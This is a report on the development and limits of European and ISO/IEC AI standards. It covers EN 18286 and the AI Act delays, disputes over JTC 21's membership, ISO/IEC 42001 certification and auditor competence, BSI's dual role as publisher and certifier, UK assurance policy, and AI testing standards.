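The standard's scope changed after the enquiry. The draft covered organisations that provide AI systems in general, while the later catalogue entry adds that the standard is primarily for those placing high-risk systems on the market. Both versions are intended to help with "applicable regulatory requirements", which is consistent with JTC 21 having written the text to support a specific law.

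### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission's first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards, but they had published none by then. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together.

EN 18286, a quality management standard, has that last problem. Its October 2025 draft takes seven definitions, including those of central terms such as "risk", "harm" and "severity", from JTC 21's planned standard on risk management. That standard was still a working draft when national bodies were being asked to approve EN 18286.

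In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. The measures allowed JTC 21's standards to go straight to publication after a successful enquiry, without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC already allowed this for drafts that needed no technical changes, so the new measures presumably help most with drafts that do need them.

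The measure is also easiest to object to on this point. The formal vote lets national bodies accept or reject the text after JTC 21 has dealt with their comments. Without it, a country that voted in favour at the enquiry may have to publish a standard containing changes it never approved. If a trade union or consumer group persuades its national body to demand an amendment and JTC 21 ignores the demand, the union or group has no further chance to have the text rejected. The vote also gives national bodies another chance to catch mistakes, such as the one in the enquiry draft of EN 18286, where the definition of "quality" cites the wrong entry for "regulatory requirements".

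A formal vote takes only eight weeks, so it explains little of the delay in the standards, which were already more than a year behind the original deadline when the first one appeared. Most of the time went on drafting, as with ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC could still defend the shortcut by arguing that late standards also do harm, because companies then face legal duties without an agreed way to meet them. EN 18286 does not seem to have used the shortcut, since its catalogue entry records the close of a formal vote.

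The other requested standards were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. In July 2026, Slovenia's national body issued draft editions of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), which covers cybersecurity.

| Area the Commission requested | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited, October 2026 |
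| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | – | Not published by July 2026 |
| Transparency for users | – | Not published by July 2026 |
| Human oversight | – | Not published by July 2026 |
| Accuracy | – | Not published by July 2026 |
| Robustness | – | Not published by July 2026 |
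| Conformity assessment | – | Not published by July 2026 |

A 12-week enquiry that opened in May would have ended in August, so the risk management standard could have met the late 2026 target if JTC 21 had few comments to resolve. Expecting few comments seems optimistic for a standard that has to cover how companies should weigh threats to people's rights.

In response to the delays, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the text. Most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied six days later.

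| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems listed by use, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement spares companies from having to comply before they know what the standards will require. But job applicants and others the Act was meant to protect must wait up to 16 months longer, partly because a committee of volunteers missed its deadline. The Act was not supposed to depend on the standards in this way. The draft of EN 18286 explains that legislators write essential requirements so that people can assess conformity even without harmonised standards.

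### Why BSI publishes a standard for EU law

BSI must adopt European Standards, including those that support laws Britain does not have, so it publishes EN 18286 as BS EN 18286. The enquiry draft lists the United Kingdom among the countries whose standards bodies have this duty.

The standard is also useful to some British companies, because the AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that sell there. The draft is written for these providers as well as for European firms. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) recommends it to businesses that develop or supply high-risk systems for the European market. A company that sells only in Britain can ignore it, since following it brings no presumption of conformity with British law.

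BSI can vote on the standards that the Commission requests, but it cannot decide the result. Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 reserves decisions to adopt, revise or withdraw these standards to "national standardisation bodies", which EU law defines as bodies that member states have notified to the Commission. The rule extends to the countries of the European Economic Area (EEA) outside the EU but not to Britain. CEN and CENELEC apply it by counting EEA members' votes separately.

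BSI therefore has a strong reason to keep ART/1 involved in JTC 21's drafting, where nobody counts votes.

### Who writes the standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed that this involves "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, her September 2025 letter opening an inquiry. Engineers can measure how often a hiring tool makes errors, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable, so it matters who sits on the committee that writes the standard.

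In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, classed 55% of 143 JTC 21 members as representing companies or consultancies. It complained to the Ombudsman that July. The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

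Both findings could be correct, even though they seem to conflict, because the campaigners counted members of the committee, whereas the questionnaire covered its working groups. The questionnaire also relied on people who chose to respond and described themselves, and the Commission did not report how many replied.

The way consultants are classified may explain much of the gap. Suppose a committee has 100 people, of whom 40 work for companies, 15 are self-employed consultants and 45 come from universities, public authorities and charities. If the consultants are counted as business, business has 55% of the members. If they call themselves "independent" and are counted with the other groups, those groups have 60%. A self-employed consultant may have no client with an interest in the standard or may be working for a large AI company, and readers can't tell which from either label. The share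 of individuals on Britain's ART/1 suggests that the category can be large enough to matter.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and the official list of JTC 21 experts shows only which national body appointed each one. The Commission holds no official statistics on the interests they represent. The CEN-CENELEC code of conduct bars participants who use information from a meeting from revealing who else took part, or for whom those people work, unless those people consent or the official minutes include these details.

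Neither count measures influence. A company that pays three people to work on standards full time can write more of a text than ten academics who attend when they can. But a few well-placed people can achieve a lot. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), they contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements that protect consumers.

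The EU pays for some of this. Its average annual grants for work on all kinds of standards, not just AI, are:

| Organisation | Interest | Average annual EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

Even with this money, the Commission accepts that such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process.

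Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members declare conflicts of interest and whose membership is public. The Commission objected that JTC 21 needs people from companies that build AI systems, and that a rule against conflicts of interest would exclude them. It also pointed out that companies are the main users of the standards.

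This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weak one against disclosure. JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer, and ask consultants to name their clients, without removing anybody. If it named organisations but not individuals, as BSI does, outsiders could check the balance of interests on the committee and its experts would not be exposed to lobbying.

### Legal status and free access

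Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin building. The builder sued the company that supplied the crushed stone, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. The court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law. It also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail and check the result.

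The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the ruling. In its later reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the final text but maintained that the technical content belongs to CEN and CENELEC. That distinction is reasonable for technical details such as the diameter of a bolt, but less convincing when the content includes a decision about what counts as severe harm to someone's rights.

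The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned access to standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, and the Commission had refused to release them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

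Because the Commission has cited EN 18286, anyone should be able to obtain it from the Commission on request. National bodies can still sell copies, and the ruling did not abolish copyright in the text. EN ISO/IEC 42001 remains an ordinary paid document because the Commission has not cited it. Standards bodies that depend on sales therefore have a reason to be wary of citation, even though citation makes their standards more useful.

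The ruling did not settle whether the public may see how a standard was developed. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, so "there cannot be an overriding public interest" in releasing them on the basis of the ruling. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho read the judgment more narrowly. She wrote that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants, so another case could still be decided either way.

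The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the important choices. A charity that wants to know why JTC 21 rejected a stricter rule on human oversight would need the minutes.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

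The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to act, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit.

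The finding is that the Commission did not fail in its duties under the present rules. It does not settle whether companies have too much influence on JTC 21. Answering that would require data on affiliations that the committee does not publish.

The rules for European standardisation may soon change. On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one in place since 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, OpenForum Europe, 2026). EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standards and better representation of smaller companies. The European Parliament and the member states must agree the final text, and they could use it to require standards bodies to disclose whom their experts work for.

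## What certification to an AI standard shows

Following ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, but the company can still ask an outside auditor to certify it, and some large customers now expect their suppliers to be certified. A certificate shows that the auditor found a working system for managing AI risks, not that any particular AI system is safe. *EN 18286*, a webinar by BSI's certification staff (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), describes ISO/IEC 42001 as assuring "the organization and its AI management system".

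### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 lists the steps a company must take and leaves most of the decisions to the company. The table is based on the text of the identical Indian edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024).

| Step | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Document what the management system covers | Which departments and AI systems to include |
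| Policy | Commit to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement | Its principles and how much risk it wants to take |
| Risk assessment | Assess consequences for itself, individuals and society, and likelihood where applicable | Which risks are acceptable |
| Impact assessment | Document what the system's use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and society | Whether to show the results to outsiders |
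| Controls | Compare its safeguards with the list in Annex A and justify any omission | Which safeguards to use and how strict to make them |
| Internal audit | Check at planned intervals that the system meets the standard and works in practice | How often to do this |
| Correction | Fix failures, find their causes and look for similar ones | What action is proportionate |

Buyers should look at a certificate's scope first. A company can limit its management system to one department, and the standard's requirements then apply only there. A bank certified for its fraud-detection team may have nothing comparable for its customer chatbot.

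Annex A contains 38 controls, according to *AI Governance and Assurance*, another BSI webinar (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026). They include keeping logs while a system is in use, giving people a way to report harm, and defining how to test a system. The company can leave out a control that its risk assessment finds unnecessary or add controls of its own, and it records these choices in a "statement of applicability". A designated manager must then approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

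Annex B gives advice on each control. For testing, it suggests that companies set acceptable error rates and evaluate the system against them. If the system falls short, the company should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", so it could still release the system.

Two other standards help with the assessments. One, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. According to an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), it keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI where needed. Its annexes list common sources of AI risk and show which risk management tasks belong to each stage of a system's life. A team that has never assessed an AI system can use the list to check for risks it has missed.

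ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that impact assessments consider a system's effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, and the needs of groups such as children and elderly people. ISO/IEC 42005 gives fuller guidance on these assessments. An auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring ISO/IEC 42005 or ISO/IEC 23894, because both contain only guidance.

### Who checks the certifier

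Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and assess one another across borders. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers of all kinds of management systems, from quality to information security. It covers impartiality, staff competence, confidentiality, complaints and the conduct of audits. It also bars the people who audited a company from deciding whether to certify it.

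ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. As reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it requires each auditor to have:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, with a minimum of one year on AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten days or three audits

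The team as a whole must know the client's industry, the relevant law, and the guidance on risk and impact assessment. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

One year of work related to AI is a modest requirement for someone who has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The standard partly makes up for this by letting specialists share the technical work within a team. Few experienced auditors were available when the standard was published, so until the end of 2027 team leaders may count information security audits in place of audits to ISO/IEC 42001.

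A company may refuse to show auditors its source code or raw data. The certifier then has to decide whether it can audit the company properly without this material. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access.

According to BSI, certifiers in Britain must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to be accredited for this work. The accreditation body, UKAS, watches certifiers carry out real audits, and in September 2025 was doing so in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were then close to accreditation and 12 more had applied.

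BSI became the first certification body with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2025, according to a company press release on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The standard had been published 23 months earlier, so companies certified in the interim had to use certifiers without UKAS accreditation for it. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, has also accredited BSI.

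Under mutual recognition agreements long coordinated by the International Accreditation Forum, accreditation bodies review each other's work and treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Singapore should then be able to rely on a certifier that UKAS has accredited. The agreements do not stop unaccredited firms from selling certificates, so buyers still need to check who accredited the certifier.

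### An audit of a customer service chatbot

Suppose a British gas supplier runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about bills and boilers. The supplier rents a language model from a developer and has added its own instructions and help pages. It applies for certification and includes the chatbot in the scope.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the scope, policy, risk criteria and statement of applicability to see whether the company is ready for the second stage. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what its documents describe.

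| Subject | Evidence the auditor might examine | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A dated assessment that covers misuse and vulnerable customers | The company let the chatbot issue refunds without assessing the change |
| Testing | The test plan, release criteria and results | The chatbot missed the criteria, and the company released it without addressing the problem |
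| Supplier | Records of how staff review the developer's updates | The developer replaced the model and nobody reviewed the new one |
| Monitoring | Chat logs, error reports and complaints | The company had switched off logging to save money |
| Human oversight | Interviews with staff who take over difficult chats | The company's procedures let staff overrule the chatbot, but in practice they cannot |
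| Correction | A complaint followed from report to remedy | The same fault recurs because nobody looked for its cause |

Omkar Joshi, who runs BSI's AI and digital business, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in August 2026 that BSI's auditors check whether human oversight is real or only recorded on a form. He expects staff to have the power to question, correct and overturn the AI's decisions. This goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, which mentions human oversight in the Annex B guidance but not in its main requirements or list of controls, so other auditors might accept less.

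Auditors grade failures to meet the standard as major or minor. The company must correct major failures before the certifier can issue a certificate, but it needs only a credible plan for correcting minor ones.

Now suppose the gas supplier passes. Before launch, it tested the chatbot on 2,000 past questions, with a limit of 2% wrong answers. The chatbot got 1.5% wrong. The auditor confirms that the test took place, that the limit came from the risk assessment and that a manager accepted the remaining risk. A month later, a customer types that the kitchen smells of gas, and the chatbot explains how to relight the boiler. The test was unlikely to reveal this danger because nearly all the questions were about bills.

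A company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be valid even if its chatbot gives 3,000 wrong answers a month, a 1.5% error rate over 200,000 chats. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the company can set its own limit at 2% and count a dangerous answer the same as a wrong billing date. The auditor does not have to ask the chatbot any questions. The developer might also change the model after the audit, and the auditor might not learn of this until the next annual visit.

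A good auditor would probably have asked about gas leaks, since the audit team has to know the client's industry, and could have recorded a failure if the impact assessment ignored them. But auditors have only a few days and see only a sample of records, and both they and the company may fail to anticipate the next dangerous question.

A company can keep its certificate after an incident if it deals with the harm, finds the cause and checks for similar faults. The standard requires companies to respond to failures, but meeting it does not guarantee that none will occur.

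Legal and technical writers interpret the certificate in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as evidence of an audited process for finding and treating AI risks, not evidence that a system is safe, lawful or fair. To guard against one likely misuse, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to state on each certificate that it does not authorise product labelling.

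### Does the process make systems safer?

Supporters of management system standards can reply that a company is more likely to find a hazard if someone has to look for it. Without the standard, the gas supplier might have had no impact assessment, no logs and nobody responsible for complaints. The duty to look for similar faults could also lead the supplier, after finding a fault involving gas leaks, to check for one involving carbon monoxide before a second customer was at risk.

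This is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research suggesting that companies that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 improve their ethical governance, readiness for digital change and organisational learning. These improvements in how a company works do not show that its AI systems harm fewer people.

Comparing the incident rates of certified and uncertified companies would be difficult. Few companies seek certificates, and those that do may already be more careful than others. A certified company might even appear worse than its competitors because it keeps better records of what goes wrong.

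*CORTEX* also points out that the standard has no list of the ways AI can fail and no method for scoring how exposed a system is. A company could therefore run every process properly and still overlook a whole type of failure. To address this gap for AI that controls physical machines, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes keeping the auditor's finding on each requirement and adding a separate diagnosis of the system's technical safeguards. The paper illustrates the method with a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi, but this cannot show that certification would have prevented the incident.

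On present evidence, certification seems likely to help most with familiar failures, such as untested updates and ignored complaints, and probably much less with hazards that nobody in the company knows how to look for.

### How many companies have certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are still rare. Joshi, an executive, estimated the worldwide total at 500 to 600 in August 2026, but this is not an official count. The ISO survey figures below come from GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards covered.

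| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,474,118 certificates to ISO 9001, on quality | GlobalSTD |
| 2024 | 96,709 certificates to ISO/IEC 27001, on information security | GlobalSTD |
| October 2025 | 26% of business leaders report steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001 | ITWeb |
| August 2026 | 500 to 600 certificates to ISO/IEC 42001 | Yicai |

On these figures, there is about one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 160 to 190 information security certificates. The 26% comes from BSI's own research, and "taking steps to align" could mean anything from buying a copy of the standard to hiring an auditor.

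AI CERTs, a training company, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic as certificate holders. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 set the rules for auditors' competence. Because these companies are so large, far more people use AI from a certified organisation than one would guess from the number of certificates.

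Commercial pressure may increase the number of certifications. According to Joshi, technology companies at the top of supply chains now often require their suppliers to meet such standards, and small firms see certification as a way to win large contracts.

### BSI as publisher and certifier

BSI represents Britain in the committees that write AI standards, sells the British editions and earns fees for certifying companies against them. On 21 July 2026, its certification staff gave a webinar on EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, and advertised BSI's training, pre-certification, assessment and testing services. Two days later BSI, as the national standards body, announced the British edition in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

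This creates a conflict of interest in principle. BSI's commercial side gains when committees write standards that need auditors, and its national role may make its certificates look more official than those of competitors such as LRQA or Intertek. Like any commercial certifier, it is also paid by the companies it assesses.

Several safeguards limit BSI's conflict of interest. Its agreement with the government bars it from running its standards work to benefit its commercial side, and it has only one vote among dozens at ISO. UKAS assesses BSI's certification business, BSI Assurance UK, just as it assesses that company's competitors.

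ISO/IEC 42006 also restricts what a certifier can sell to a company it certifies. The certifier may not give the company consultancy on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, carry out its internal audits, or recommend specific solutions. Nor may it outsource the certification work. It can teach public courses that use generic material, and visit the company before an audit to settle the scope and check that the company is ready. A certifier may therefore offer a "pre-certification" service only if it does not turn into advice.

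These rules protect individual audits better than they protect buyers from exaggerated marketing. The March 2026 webinar by Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati quotes satisfied clients, including a medical company that takes its certificate to mean that doctors "can trust the system" to give reliable and accurate guidance. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit cannot establish that a system's guidance can be trusted in this way. BSI's staff gave a more accurate account in July, but BSI benefits if customers believe the clients' claims.

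Both webinars also overstated the law by claiming that any provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system in the EU would need a third-party assessment. The AI Act lets providers of most systems that it lists by use, such as hiring software, assess their own compliance, and it does not require deployers to undergo third-party assessment. The mistake may be innocent, but it makes BSI's services seem more necessary than they are.

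BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors while announcing its own accreditation, so the warning suits its interests. It is still fair, because buyers have few ways other than accreditation to tell a careful auditor from a careless one.

### BSI's tests of AI systems

BSI also sells assessments of AI systems themselves. In its AI Performance service, a customer supplies a model, a dataset and the results it claims. BSI runs tests, checks the claimed figures and issues a report and a confirmation letter. Several of its measures come from ISO/IEC documents, including the specification on testing classifiers.

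The customer can instead send a spreadsheet of predictions the model has already made. BSI can then check the calculations, but the spreadsheet alone does not prove that the model on sale produced those predictions.

Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that Corsight, which makes facial recognition software, holds both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and BSI's AI Performance mark. For the mark, BSI looked at bias, performance on degraded images and how Corsight manages the software over its life. A police force deciding whether to buy the software would learn more about its accuracy from those tests than from the certificate.

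In March 2026 the service covered image analysis, classification and biometric identification, but BSI did not list language models. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI had launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management. A language model scheme is closer to what the gas supplier's customers need, provided its tests include questions about gas leaks.

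The biometrics scheme follows a step by BSI towards assessing systems under EU law. BSI (2026) announced in March that RvA had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric systems under the AI Act. The accreditation covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by physical or behavioural traits.

Certifiers can also combine a management system audit to ISO/IEC 42001 with certification of AI products, processes or services under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2025). This avoids repeating the same checks, but the assessor still has to examine the product.

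### British policy on third-party assurance

The British government wants more independent checking of AI but has not made it compulsory. Its main plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), treats assurance as an industry to develop as well as a protection for the public. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimates that the market's contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent assurers make up a relatively small part of the market.

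The department considered three ways to raise quality, according to the law firm Burges Salmon: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms. It chose to start with individuals. According to Wiggin (2025), another law firm, the department judged the market too young for general requirements on firms' practices and skills.

The certifiers that UKAS was preparing to accredit for ISO/IEC 42001 all audit against the same published requirements, under rules used for years to certify other management systems. A firm that offers to test a chatbot for bias or try to break its safeguards may use its own methods, so an accreditation body has less to assess it against.

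In June 2026 the UK government launched a consortium with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, to develop the AI assurance profession (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026)). BCS had said the consortium's first-year tasks were a code of ethics and a skills framework. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the AI Security Institute are responsible for innovation and measurement, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group.

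Professional qualifications should make it easier to identify competent assurers, but they do not give anyone the right to inspect a system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that even the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. A company that expects an unfavourable result can decline to take part.

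Assurers also need better tests. NPL's new Centre for AI Measurement asked for evidence by 9 October 2026 on which testing problems it should tackle first. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) explains that a good result on one dataset is not enough, because a buyer also needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and whether it applies to the buyer's own data, staff and procedures.

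## What ISO/IEC test standards measure and what they leave out

ISO and IEC also publish documents on testing an AI system itself, rather than auditing a company's management. These documents help testers choose tests, run them and report the results, but generally leave others to decide how many failures are too many. They are also better developed for older kinds of AI. A specification for testing classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, has been available since 2022. The specification for chatbots is still at an early stage, and its planned scope excludes AI agents, which act by using other software.

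### Standards for particular properties

Most of the stages below come from BSI's June 2026 list and the committee history in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

| Document | Property | Approach | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of classifiers | Measures calculated from right and wrong answers | Published October 2022; full standard at enquiry |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Overview of methods | Published 2021 |
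| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks | Mathematical proof | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks | Statistics | SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal, April 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Framework for observing a system and taking over from it | Published April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety | Survey of risks and methods | Published January 2024 |
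| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety | Requirements | In preparation |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570 | Reliability | Not yet public | Drafting due to begin October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Guidance on finding and treating risks | Drafting since June 2026 |

An agreed way to measure classifiers is useful because a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Software that approves every payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. A rival product flags 150 payments, 75 of them correctly. It is also 99% accurate, since it makes 100 mistakes (75 false alarms and 25 missed frauds), but it catches 75% of the fraud (its "recall"), and half of the payments it flags are fraudulent (its "precision"). If both sellers have to report the same measures, neither can quote only the most flattering one.

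These measures work because each payment has a right answer. A chatbot can explain a gas bill correctly in many ways, so someone has to judge whether each answer is good enough. The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating systems that process language, covers this problem. It includes requirements for how testers calculate metrics and for the technical resources they use, and guidance on interpreting the results.

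ISO/IEC TS 8200 concerns whether people can see what an automated system is doing and take control of it. For example, when a self-driving car hands over to its driver, the driver needs time to react and the car has to stay safe in the meantime.

The documents on functional safety and reliability are at an earlier stage of development. In June 2026, BSI still listed ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned requirements on functional safety, as a proposal. ISO/IEC TS 25568 covers, according to its published scope, where the risks of generative AI come from, who faces them and how to treat them. A tester could use it to decide what to test but would need another document for the test methods.

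### Proving that a network is robust

A neural network is robust if small, irrelevant changes to its input do not change its answer. A tester can try 1,000 slightly altered photos of a dog, but there are always more to try. Formal methods, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, can check the network's answer for every photo within a stated range of alterations.

ISO/IEC (2025) set out how this works in a draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3. The tester combines three statements:

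Φ = α ∧ φ ∧ ¬β

Here α limits the inputs, for example to photos slightly darker or lighter than a reference photo of a dog. φ is the network, written as equations for what each neuron calculates, and β is the desired result, the label "dog". ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such statements, then looks for a photo that makes all of Φ true. That photo would be within the allowed range but have the wrong label, so finding one disproves the property. If the solver shows that no such photo exists, the property holds for every photo in the range, including untested ones.

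The calculation soon becomes too hard because checking even basic properties of deep neural networks is "NP-hard", which means no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. Testers can simplify the network, but they lose precision. Suppose a network copies a number between 0 and 1 into two neurons and subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. A simplified check that uses only the range of each neuron can show that the result lies between −1 and 1, but cannot confirm that it is below 0.5.

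The drafters call a check like this sound but incomplete, meaning that it never confirms a false property but can fail to confirm a true one.

Chatbots are hard to verify by proof, partly because of their size and partly because a proof needs a mathematical statement of what the system should do. Nobody has such a statement for "gives safe advice about a boiler". The planned third part of the robustness series, on statistical methods, might suit large systems better. Statistical methods can estimate a failure rate from a sample without a model of every neuron, but they can't prove that the system does what it should.

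### The 42119 testing series

SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 42119, its main series on AI testing, with SC 7, the ISO/IEC committee for software engineering. The four parts most relevant here are all technical specifications, and only one has been published.

| Part | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second final draft, February 2026 |
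| 7 | Red teaming | Project registered April 2025 |
| 8 | Quality of generative AI that takes in and produces text | Project began September 2025 |

#### Choosing tests by risk

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adapts the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on general software testing to AI. A tester first identifies a system's risks, then chooses tests that address them. Some tests come from ordinary software work, and others are specific to AI, such as checks on data quality or on the trained model. Part 2 also covers test records and measures of coverage, which show how much of the system the tests have exercised.

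This approach could have helped the gas supplier, whose test questions were nearly all about bills. If it had started with a list of risks that included unsafe advice about leaks, it would have had a reason to write questions about them. But the method cannot help with a risk that nobody lists.

#### Simulation and evaluation

Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which it groups under the term "verification and validation analysis" and treats as a complement to testing.

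Simulation is mainly useful for machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Engineers can change one condition at a time, such as the weather, and study cases that would be dangerous to create on a real road. They need a prototype before they can do this.

Evaluation includes benchmarks, which score systems on a fixed set of tasks, and calibration tests, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and only 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. That matters if a company relies on the model's confidence to decide when to pass a customer to a member of staff.

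Part 3 has moved slowly. SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal in April 2022, and members voted on a final draft between July and September 2025. ISO recorded in October 2025 that the draft had gone back to the committee. ISO/IEC registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026, and BSI still listed part 3 as awaiting approval that June. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, had prematurely reported that part 3 had advanced to the publication stage.

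#### Red teaming

Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming any type of AI system. According to ISO/IEC, it will cover choosing objectives and lines of attack, planning and carrying out the exercise, and reporting the findings. The project began on 15 April 2025 and has not visibly moved beyond the preparatory stage.

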